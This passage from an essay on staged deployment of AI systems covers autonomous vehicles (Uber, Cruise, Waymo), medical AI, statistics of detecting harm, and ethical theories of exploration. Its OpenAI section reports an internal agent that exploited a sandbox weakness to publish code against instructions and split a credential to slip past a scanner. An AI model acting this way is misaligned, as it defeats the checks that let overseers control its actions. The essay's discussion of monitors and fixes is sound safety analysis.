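| Shadow mode | Disagreements with doctors, dangerous proposals, software faults | The hospital's safety committee | Switch it off, which changes nobody's treatment |
| Under a doctor who can intervene | How often doctors overrule it, and which errors they miss | The hospital and a review board | Doctors go back to choosing every dose |
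| A small group without individual checks | Bleeds and clots, compared with similar patients in ordinary care | An independent monitoring committee | Doctors take over and examine everyone it has dosed |
| More patients or wider powers | Rare harms, and differences between hospitals | The monitoring committee and the regulator | Restore the last safe version or remove the new power |

In shadow mode, the system proposes a dose for each real patient, but the doctor sets the dose without using the proposal. This tests the software on real, incomplete records at no risk to patients. It can't show whether patients would do better on the system's doses, and it can hide errors that build up. Suppose the system wrongly raises a patient's current dose by 5% each week. In shadow mode the doctor sets the actual dose, so each proposal is only 5% too high. If the system set the doses and nobody corrected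 it, the dose would be 63% too high after ten weeks.

In the second stage, the number of times doctors overrule the system understates its errors. If they reject four doses in 100 and a second check finds that they approved one more bad dose, the system's error rate is five in 100. The hospital needs to know that rate before it stops having doctors review the doses.

Outside medicine, companies often decide on each step themselves. California is an exception for self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment, and can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*).

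### What a stage can detect

The formula behind the rule of three also gives the chance that a stage will miss a harm entirely. For a harm that strikes one user in 10,000, independently of the others, the results are:

| Users in the stage | Expected cases | Chance of no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |

A company that tests on 1,000 people will therefore usually miss this harm. If it then releases the system to 100 million people, about 10,000 of them will be harmed unless somebody notices and stops it.

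The company also has to hear about the cases. If only one victim in ten reports the harm, the company will receive one report on average from a group of 100,000, and there is a 37% chance it will receive none.

Harms that also happen for other reasons are much harder to detect. Suppose one user in 1,000 would have a serious bleed anyway, and the system causes one extra bleed per 10,000 users. In a group of 100,000, the company would expect 110 bleeds instead of 100. Chance alone typically moves the total by about ten in either direction, so the extra cases would not stand out. Even if the company knew the ordinary rate exactly, it would need about 800,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If it had to estimate that rate from a comparison group, it would need more than 1.6 million people in each group.

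### Late harm and harm to bystanders

A bigger group doesn't help if the company expands to the next stage before the harm appears. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 users and doubles the number every week. The system harms one user in 10,000, but the harm takes eight weeks to show, and stopping use does not prevent it. In week 12, only the 16,000 people who had joined by week 4 have used the system long enough for the harm to show, so the company would expect to see one or two cases. By then it has about four million users, of whom about 400 have been or will be harmed. To avoid this, the company has to wait at each stage for at least as long as the harm takes to appear, and it may not know how long that is.

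Harm to bystanders can go uncounted, because they have no account with the company and may not know that an AI system was involved. In October 2025, a routing error sent a driverless Waymo car onto a freeway near San Francisco that it was not qualified to use, and the car stopped in a traffic lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that an SUV tried to get around the car and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

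Waymo reported the crash to the federal road safety regulator. But the company's safety comparison with human drivers would leave it out, because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo car. Excluding crashes without contact makes the comparison consistent with police records, which don't count vehicles that nobody hit. This probably makes little difference to the totals, since Understanding AI found only two such cases among 78 serious crashes. But if a system's main danger was causing other people to collide, the same rule would leave out most of the harm.

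### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber was at the second stage, in which the software drove and an operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent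 it, and to rely on the operator instead.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At 45 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 60 metres to stop. The car was more than 100 metres away when its sensors first detected the woman it hit.

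The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for making such a failure likely. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests without fully replacing them. After each trip, it could review how the operator had behaved, but it rarely did.

The NTSB called the distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Complacency can cancel out improvements in the software. Suppose an early version makes ten dangerous errors per 1,000 hours and the operator misses 2% of them. A later version makes one per 1,000 hours, but the operator has become bored and misses 20%. Both versions cause one accident every 5,000 hours.

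Uber also had warnings before the death. Its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor rear-end crashes, but one car drove into a bollard in a bicycle lane. Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

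The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight as a factor. It recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review the plan before issuing a permit. After the fatal crash, Uber adopted three safeguards it could have used earlier. It brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made the Volvo's own braking available during tests.

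### How Cruise lost its permits

California had a permit system, but it relied on companies to report honestly. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked and stopped on top of her. According to The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety*, the car then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

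Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, but disastrous in the rare case where somebody is under the car. A fleet could drive for years without encountering that case, so good results at earlier stages are weak evidence of how the software would handle it.

Cruise met with the California DMV the next day. In its suspension order, the DMV says that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. It received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise kept its permits for driverless testing and deployment for three weeks after the crash, until the DMV suspended them on 24 October, according to Luu's summary of a report to the boards of Cruise and General Motors. The DMV's two main reasons were the danger to the public and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement. The DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test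 with a safety driver, so the suspension moved the company back a stage.

A fix for one rare case can also cause trouble in another. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers probably studied the Cruise crash and may have made their cars less likely to move after a collision. In November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo car in Arizona, and it ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. His foot was not broken. There is no proof that the Cruise crash influenced the car's behaviour, but the Arizona incident shows that stopping and staying still is not safe after every crash.

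### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has far more driverless experience than Cruise had. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, 95% fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers. It also reports 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

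To calculate these figures, Waymo counts every qualifying crash that involves one of its cars, whoever was at fault, and divides by the miles driven. The human rate comes from police reports and traffic data for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upwards. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

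The reduction in serious crashes is also too large to be luck. Waymo had about three, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even if Waymo was lucky and would normally have had nine, a plausible upper limit, the reduction would still be about 85%.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. It has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their test requires driving those miles without a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on the news site tucson.com, reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but any count that ignores fault must include his death.

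The total also combines many versions of the software. If a new version made Waymo's cars as dangerous as human drivers, it would cause about one serious crash in its first five million miles, with a 35% chance of causing none. So the company can't rely on crash counts to approve an update. It says it instead uses a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. The crash data then serve as a check on that decision.

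Independent researchers found a similar but more modest result. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of hundreds of crashes involving driverless and supervised test cars. They excluded the 78% that they judged too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers.

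The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco comparison may be unfair to Waymo because its cars drove mainly in the city, while the human figures also covered Oakland and other surrounding areas.

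Teoh and colleagues add several cautions. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be injured. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". The results may not hold in new cities or for other companies, and the study depends on Waymo's own count of its miles.

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) makes a different criticism, that robotaxis could add car trips or draw people away from public transport, which is safer. The weaker part of its case is that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, an increase of 0.4% (not 2.6%, as the article states). City totals are weak evidence about Waymo, because its cars do only a small share of the driving.

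If a Waymo mile causes 18% as many injury crashes as a human-driven mile, the service reduces these crashes only if more than 18% of its miles replace miles that people would have driven. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service could increase the number of crashes, but that does not follow from its figures. If every trip replaced a train journey, crashes would rise however little total driving increased. The 18% threshold is low enough that Waymo probably does reduce injuries, but nobody can confirm this without knowing how its passengers would otherwise have travelled.

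Waymo has also suspended a service it had already introduced. In May 2026, it paused freeway rides in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites, although federal data showed no crashes around such sites in Phoenix. A pause like this slightly inconveniences passengers but protects people who never chose to take part.

### Approving updates in advance

A company that makes a significant change to a medical device usually needs new permission from the FDA. Getting permission each time would be slow for software that changes every month. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise planned changes in advance, under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under FDA guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the company sets out these changes in a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes, explains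 how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits.

For the blood-thinner system, a plan might let the company retrain the software every month on new patients' results. Each new version would have to pass the same safety tests before release, and the company would restore the previous version if bleeding rose above a set rate. A change outside the plan, such as extending the system to a different drug, would normally need another application.

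This allows continuing improvement, but approval now depends on the tests in the plan. If each monthly update had a 1% chance of containing a dangerous fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such fault within five years would be 45%. The company still needs to release each update in stages and watch for harm, even if the FDA has already authorised it.

### AI prescription renewals in Utah

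In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs used for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. The system may renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, so it has much less freedom than the blood-thinner system. It is also not allowed to handle controlled substances or change a patient's treatment, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

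Doctors check the system's recommendations during the first phase, but accounts differ on when that phase ends. The JAMA Health Forum article says that doctors will review the first 250 patients, while Medical Economics (2026) reports that they will review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would provide little more than one case per drug.

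Even 250 decisions per class would be a small sample. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. The state also shouldn't move to the next phase just because the reviews are complete. It needs to decide in advance how many errors, and of what kind, would keep doctors in charge.

Results from the first five months came out in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. If the system had acted alone, six or seven of every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that the reviewing doctor did not support. Some of those disagreements may have been trivial, and the system may have been right in others.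 The doctors worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the state has started an independent review.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state's AI office answered that a doctor was still reviewing every recommendation. That answers the worry about immediate danger, but not the board's concern that patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Even if a doctor looking at one request agrees that the renewal is reasonable, the patient may still suffer later because nobody examined her. To detect such harm, the state would have to follow patients over time and compare them with people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

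### OpenAI pauses an internal agent

OpenAI used its own employees as an early test group for a model designed to work unsupervised for long periods, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It gave them limited access, monitored their use, and soon found failures that its earlier tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then submitted the code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but six later record-setting entries drew on it. Nobody was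 hurt, but the case shows that shutting down an agent does not undo the release of what it has already sent out.

In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it ran the code, so the scanner did not detect it. A shield that checks each action separately can miss this kind of plan.

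OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

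This is a good example of staged deployment working. The developers watched closely, found faults while only a small group had access, and stopped before they gave access to more people. The evidence that they fixed the faults is weaker. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the model still tried to evade its limits, and replaying known incidents is a limited test of how it would behave in new ones.

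The blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI mostly improved its ability to catch the behaviour and did not remove the model's tendency to try it. He accepts that releasing a system step by step can work if developers use each step to find and fix the underlying problem. If they only patch individual failures, he argues, a more capable model will find the gaps that remain. OpenAI did try to change the model itself by working on how well it remembers instructions, but he doubts forgetfulness was the main cause of the behaviour.

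A simple estimate from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good could help developers decide how much testing is enough. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past incidents whose kind has occurred only once. If employees have recorded 40 incidents and 12 of them are of kinds seen only once, the chance is about 30%, and it would be too early to expand the deployment. The estimate assumes that the model and its uses stay the same, so the count would have to restart after a major update.

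OpenAI published its account on 20 July, a day before it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its caution in one limited deployment did not protect people outside the company from another of its activities.

### Is the public the test group?

OpenAI argues that tests before release can never fully match real use, so developers have to learn from limited deployment. The evidence supports this. OpenAI's earlier tests missed the sandbox escape, and no simulation could have provided the crash record Waymo built up on real roads. Staged release also puts fewer people at risk than releasing to everybody at once. If a product harms one user in 10,000, a company that stops after its first 100,000 users has harmed about ten people, while releasing it to 100 million at once would have harmed about 10,000.

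Critics can reply that those ten people were still test subjects, whether or not the company called it a test. How serious this objection is depends on whether the people exposed knew about the risk and chose to take it. OpenAI's employees knew they were using an experimental model. Utah's patients choose to ask for a renewal, though they may not know how little evidence there is about long-term harm. The woman in Tempe had no choice, and Uber could have learned from its own videos that its operators were inattentive.

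The case for staged release is strong when developers have already used the safer methods and act on what they learn at each stage. It is much weaker when they treat a lack of complaints as proof of safety, or when only the company that wants to expand sees the results. Where bystanders are at risk, a public body should approve each stage and set the stopping conditions in advance.

Such a body also needs enough data to judge. American rules require robotaxi companies to report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. When a company does not, the public and independent researchers cannot calculate how many crashes its cars have per mile.

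## When is it right to let a system learn on people?

Even a regulator that knows exactly how often a robotaxi crashes still has to decide how much danger the car may pose to people while its driving improves. Philosophers have approached such decisions in three main ways. Some add up the expected harm and benefit across everyone. Others ask whether anybody is being used merely as a means. A third group asks whether each person affected could reasonably accept the risk. These approaches often lead to the same decision, but they can lead to different ones when a few people bear the harm and many others benefit.

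### Weighing harm now against benefit later

On the simplest view, a trial is right if it will probably prevent more harm than it causes. In symbols, the condition is

C < P × G × N

where C is the expected number of deaths in the trial, P is the chance that it finds a better policy, G is the share of later people whom that policy would save, and N is the number of later people. Suppose testing a new dose would cost 20 lives on average. It has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a treatment that saves one more patient in 100, and 100,000 later patients would get that treatment. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 100 lives, so the test should go ahead.

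The best-known argument of this kind for AI is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled 500 possible futures for self-driving cars. They compared selling the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting never reduced deaths, and in some futures it added more than half a million.

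RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In one, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040. These are adopted faster, doing 80% of the driving after 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

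The model assumes that the cars improve faster when the public drives them more. Public driving may matter less to that improvement than it seemed to in 2017. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 271 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. If a limited fleet and a simulator can produce most of the improvement, a regulator can wait for safer cars and get them in less than 20 years.

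Somebody also has to show that the cars are 10% safer. If researchers counted only deaths, they would need roughly 70 billion miles of driving for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that small. Injuries are more common, so researchers who counted those instead would need about a billion miles. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure a car's safety before people use it widely. She also worried that one crash could cause a backlash that halted the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her husband ran a robotics company that worked on self-driving technology, though RAND says he had no influence on the report.

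The same reasoning could justify releasing a self-driving car that is more dangerous than a human driver. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% more dangerous did a tenth of the driving, they would cause about 370 extra deaths a year. Suppose that using them for three years meant a car 90% safer than a human driver arrived one year sooner. In that year, with the same share of the driving, the safer car would save about 3,330 people, three times the number of extra deaths the early cars had caused. Most people would still object to a regulator that knowingly licensed the more dangerous car.

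Such calculations are even more permissive for widely used AI systems. When N is in the hundreds of millions, a very small benefit to each later user can outweigh serious harm to a few early ones. The developer usually estimates P and G itself and has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

### Hospitals that learn from routine care

A more careful case for learning on people comes from medicine. *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (Faden, Kass and colleagues, 2013) starts from the harm hospitals do by not learning. It cites estimates that several hundred thousand Americans die needlessly each year from medical mistakes, and that adults get only about half of the treatments doctors recommend. Concerns about research oversight nearly stopped the expansion of a programme that had saved thousands of lives by preventing bloodstream infections in intensive care. Few people had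 raised similar concerns about the infections, which killed around 30,000 patients a year.

Faden and colleagues therefore reject the sharp line between research and care that American rules have drawn since the 1970s. They propose seven obligations. The first four are to respect patients' rights and dignity, to respect clinicians' judgement, to give each patient optimal care, and to avoid imposing risks unrelated to the treatment. Hospitals must also reduce unjust inequalities in health and keep learning from the care they give. The last obligation is for patients to contribute to some of this learning.

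A hospital would not always need patients' consent. Few patients care deeply about how often staff repeat a simple laboratory test, so a hospital could compare two testing schedules without asking each patient. A comparison that limited a choice that matters to patients, or that might leave them worse off, could require their express consent.

The duty to give optimal care goes well beyond adding up lives, because the hospital has to compare each patient's expected result with what she would have had if nobody were trying to learn from her treatment. But Faden and colleagues do not rank the seven obligations, so they don't settle what to do when slightly worse care today would teach doctors a great deal.

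The argument for a patient's duty also applies less well to companies. Patients benefit from what hospitals learned from earlier patients, and Faden and colleagues defend the duty as a way to secure fair, affordable and high-quality care. A chatbot company that keeps its findings to itself can't expect its users to feel the same duty.

### Using people merely as means

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because we use one another all the time. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver has agreed to do the job and is paid for it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill interprets the principle as a ban on involving people in plans they could not in principle consent to. Deception breaks this rule, since nobody can consent to a plan hidden from them. The Zurich researchers who secretly posted AI comments on Reddit therefore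 used people merely as a means, whether or not the comments hurt anyone.

Companies may reply that their users agreed to experiments when they accepted the terms of service. The researchers who altered Facebook's news feeds in January 2012 wrote that accepting the company's data policy amounted to informed consent. But in January, Facebook's description of how it used people's data did not include the word "research", which the company added in May. Even with that word, the policy would not have told users that Facebook might hide cheerful posts from them to see how they reacted.

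Terms of service can plausibly cover trials that users would expect and can easily undo, such as a code editor testing which suggestions programmers accept. They are too vague to cover a trial that could injure someone. People who rely on a service for work or to keep in touch with friends may have no realistic way to refuse the terms.

Some methods of exploration depend on withholding information. Slivkins analyses a website that recommends options to users who can ignore its advice. If the site shared all its information, too few users would explore, so it has to withhold some. This need not be deception, because in Slivkins's model the users know the rule by which the site chooses its messages. They could agree to that rule without knowing when they are the ones exploring, much as patients in a blinded trial agree not to know which treatment they get. A company relying on this defence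 would have to explain its rule in words ordinary users understand.

Kant's principle is harder to apply to bystanders. A company testing a car may endanger a pedestrian without using her, since the test would have gone just as well if she had not been there. If the company wants the car to learn to avoid pedestrians by encountering them, it uses her without her consent. The danger to her is the same in both cases, so she needs more protection than a ban on using people.

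In *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) argues that developers who test in public places could not fully respect consent or the right to withdraw without severely changing their tests. He concludes that this research needs its own ethical rules.

Emergency medicine offers one possible model. Since 1996, the FDA has allowed some trials on patients who are too ill to consent and whose relatives cannot be reached in time. Researchers must consult the community beforehand, announce the trial publicly and have an independent committee monitor the results. The trial must also offer patients a prospect of direct benefit, which a pedestrian near a test car may not have. A public body could hold hearings and vote on whether to permit tests that put bystanders at risk. But a resident who opposed the test would not have consented to it just because the vote passed, so the risk must still be one she could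 reasonably accept.

### Could each person accept the risk?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, which holds that an action is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates this with a choice between killing a man called Bob and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. Contractualists compare Bob's complaint with that of any one other person, and Bob's is stronger because death is far worse than slight discomfort. They do not add up the discomfort of all ten million, though the total might outweigh Bob's death.

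When the harm is only a risk, nobody knows in advance who will be in Bob's position. Endörfer discusses aeroplane parts that occasionally fall on people who live below flight paths. Suppose ten million people who never fly each have a one-in-a-million chance of being severely injured this way during their lives, so about ten of them will be hurt. Under *ex ante* contractualism, we compare the complaints people have before anyone is hurt. Each person on the ground can complain only about a tiny risk, which is outweighed by each passenger's complaint about losing the benefits of flying, so air travel is acceptable. Under *ex post* contractualism, we compare the complaints people will have afterwards. About ten people will have severe injuries, which are much worse than any one passenger's loss of a trip, so air travel is wrong.

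Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of full recovery and a one-in-1,000 chance of death. A parent thinking only of her own child might well choose the second vaccine. Frick argues that if the gamble is right for each child considered alone, it is right for all million, even though about 1,000 will die. Someone who judged by how each child fared afterwards would compare a death with a paralysed leg and have to choose the first vaccine.

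The vaccine example is persuasive because every child takes the risk for their own recovery. Many patients in drug trials do the same. The people under the flight paths get only the risk, as do many bystanders near test cars and the strangers whose computers an AI agent might reach during training.

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the choice as a dilemma. If people may object based on the actual outcome, most public policies become hard to justify, because nearly all of them create some risk. If people may object based only on what they could expect, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

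Judging the risk beforehand can also reward ignorance. Suppose trials of a dosing system will kill one patient in 1,000, and every death will be among the one in ten who have weak kidneys, which makes their risk one in 100. If the hospital has not looked into who is vulnerable, every patient appears to have a one-in-1,000 risk, which is much easier to justify. To prevent this, the hospital should have to use the risk for each group it could identify with reasonable effort.

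Judging afterwards has a different problem: the result depends on how many people are exposed to the risk. Contractualists who judge afterwards refuse to discount a victim's complaint when the harm is foreseeable, which Endörfer defines as at least one person being almost certain to suffer it. If 1,000 hospital patients each face a one-in-100,000 risk of death, there is only a 1% chance that any of them will die. If 500 million chatbot users each face a one-in-100-million risk, about five will die, and at least one death is nearly certain. This approach is therefore stricter about the chatbot, although each hospital patient faces a risk 1,000 times as high.

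A more useful rule for bystanders is to permit a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. A test car would have to be at least as safe for a pedestrian as the human-driven car it replaces. This is stricter than RAND's threshold of 10% safer on average, because a car can be safer overall and still more dangerous to cyclists. It can still be less strict than requiring near-perfection. Until developers can show that the software meets this standard, they would have to protect people in another way, such as with an attentive safety driver.

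### When another group raises the cost of learning

The moral theories leave open how to divide the burden of exploration among people in the same trial. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, ask when a particular group bears too much of it. They also ask how much a ban on giving anyone a treatment that looks worse would slow learning, and whether it would create other kinds of unfairness.

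More data from other people usually helps a learner, but *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes an exception. In its example, an app directs travellers who must cross one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of travellers, can use only the top bridge. Within the minority, 95% can use only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either. The app favours options it knows little about, as the UCB1 rule does.

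With only the minority using it, the app would collect plenty of data about the bottom bridge and send the travellers who have a choice over the top one. When the majority joins, the app learns a lot about the top bridge and sends those travellers over the bottom one instead. The majority's presence therefore harms the minority if the top bridge is better and helps it if the bottom bridge is better.

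Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the minority's two results, with and without the majority. When the majority's presence hurts, the minority's total loss grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of travellers. If the minority uses the app alone, its total loss stays below a fixed amount.

The harm in this example is small, however, because the bridges' average rewards differ by only 1/√T. With a million travellers, 2,500 have a choice of bridge, and even if all of them took the worse one, they would lose only 2.5 units of reward in total, where one trip can earn at most 1. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example somewhat pathological, because the harm disappears if the number of travellers grows without limit while the difference between the bridges stays the same. Raghavan and colleagues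 also found that the harm nearly vanishes when travellers' situations vary enough for the app to learn without deliberate exploration. Their result shows that adding data can harm a minority, but not that serious harm of this kind is common.

### Dividing the cost of exploration

Baek and Farias are more concerned with one group doing all the exploring for another. They use dosing of the blood thinner warfarin as a case study, because the right dose can vary tenfold between patients and may be related to race and age.

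A simplified version of their main example has 10,000 patients in two equal groups. Patients in group A can take a drug that works 60% of the time, and those in group B can take a different drug that works 80% of the time. Both groups can also take a new drug that works 50% of the time, but nobody knows its success rate yet. Giving a patient the new drug instead therefore lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points in group A and 30 in group B.

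By Lai and Robbins's formula, group A alone would need about 451 trials to rule out the new drug and would lose about 45 successes. Group B alone would need about 41 trials, because the gap between the drugs is larger and easier to detect, and would lose about 12 successes. If the groups share their results, the smallest possible total loss is about 45. The system achieves this by giving all 451 trials to group A, which loses as many successes as it would alone, while group B learns from the results without losing any.

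Baek and Farias proved that algorithms that minimise total regret often divide exploration in this way. Their alternative comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It compares each group's loss with what it would have lost alone, then maximises the product

(gain to A) × (gain to B)

Both groups have to benefit, because the product is zero when either gains nothing. In the example, group B takes about 21 of the trials and loses about 6 successes, half what it would have lost alone. Group A takes the other 430 and loses 43, about 2 fewer than it would have alone. The total loss rises from 45 to 49.

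| | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 45 | 12 | 57 |
| Smallest total loss | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Nash's rule | 43 | 6 | 49 |

In the warfarin data, Baek and Farias also found that sharing the benefits more evenly increased total regret only slightly. But under Nash's rule, their standard of fairness, group A still bears most of the loss, because it would have faced a harder learning problem without group B. Someone who thinks that groups should bear equal losses could reasonably reject the rule. The rule also doesn't specify how to divide losses within a group.

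### A guarantee for every person

*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) proposes a guarantee for each individual. The system may explore only if the person can expect to do at least as well as with the default option, the one she would have chosen without the system. The system must calculate this expectation using all the information it has.

In their example, the default could be worth anything from 0 to 30, option 2 from 0 to 20, and option 3 from 0 to 10, with every whole number equally likely. The averages are 15, 10 and 5. Each option's reward is fixed and the same for everybody, so one try reveals it. The first person gets the default, which turns out to be worth 8.

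The next person may try option 2, since its expected value is 10. Option 3 has an expected value of only 5, so the system cannot simply recommend it. But it can hold a lottery with a 60% chance of option 2 and a 40% chance of option 3, because

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8

If option 2 turns out to be worth 9, option 3 could still be better, because it might be worth 10. The system may now offer a 75% chance of option 2 and a 25% chance of option 3, since 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 is also 8. Once it has tried every option that might be better, it gives everyone the best one.

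The lottery raises the same dispute as Frick's vaccines. Before the draw, the person can expect to do as well as with the default, but the system may then send her to an option with a lower expected value. In the second lottery, this happens even though one option is already known to be worth 9. Bahar and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, under which the system may recommend an option only if that option itself is expected to match the default. Their strictest standard requires the system to choose whatever looks best for each person, which leaves little room to learn. They say relaxing this standard may be impossible in some settings, such as health care.

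The guarantee can leave later people worse off. If the default is worth more than 10, which happens about 65% of the time, the system may never explore. With a default worth 11, there is a 43% chance that option 2 is better, but the system will never try it. In the worst case with 30 options and rewards from 0 to 30, the best results without the guarantee are at least 19 times as good as the best results with it. In more favourable cases, the difference is less than 15%.

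An option with an acceptable expected value can also carry a small chance of disaster. A dose that helps most patients and kills a few might match the default on average. In a high-stakes setting, a guarantee about averages therefore needs a separate limit on severe harm. It also needs a reliable estimate of how well a new option will work, which is often what a trial is meant to find out.

### Two lists of conditions

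A review committee needs conditions it can check. In 2000, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues proposed seven such conditions for clinical research: social or scientific value, scientific validity, fair selection of participants, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review, informed consent, and respect for participants throughout the study.

In 2016 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed sixteen conditions for introducing experimental technology into society. He grouped them under four principles from medical ethics:

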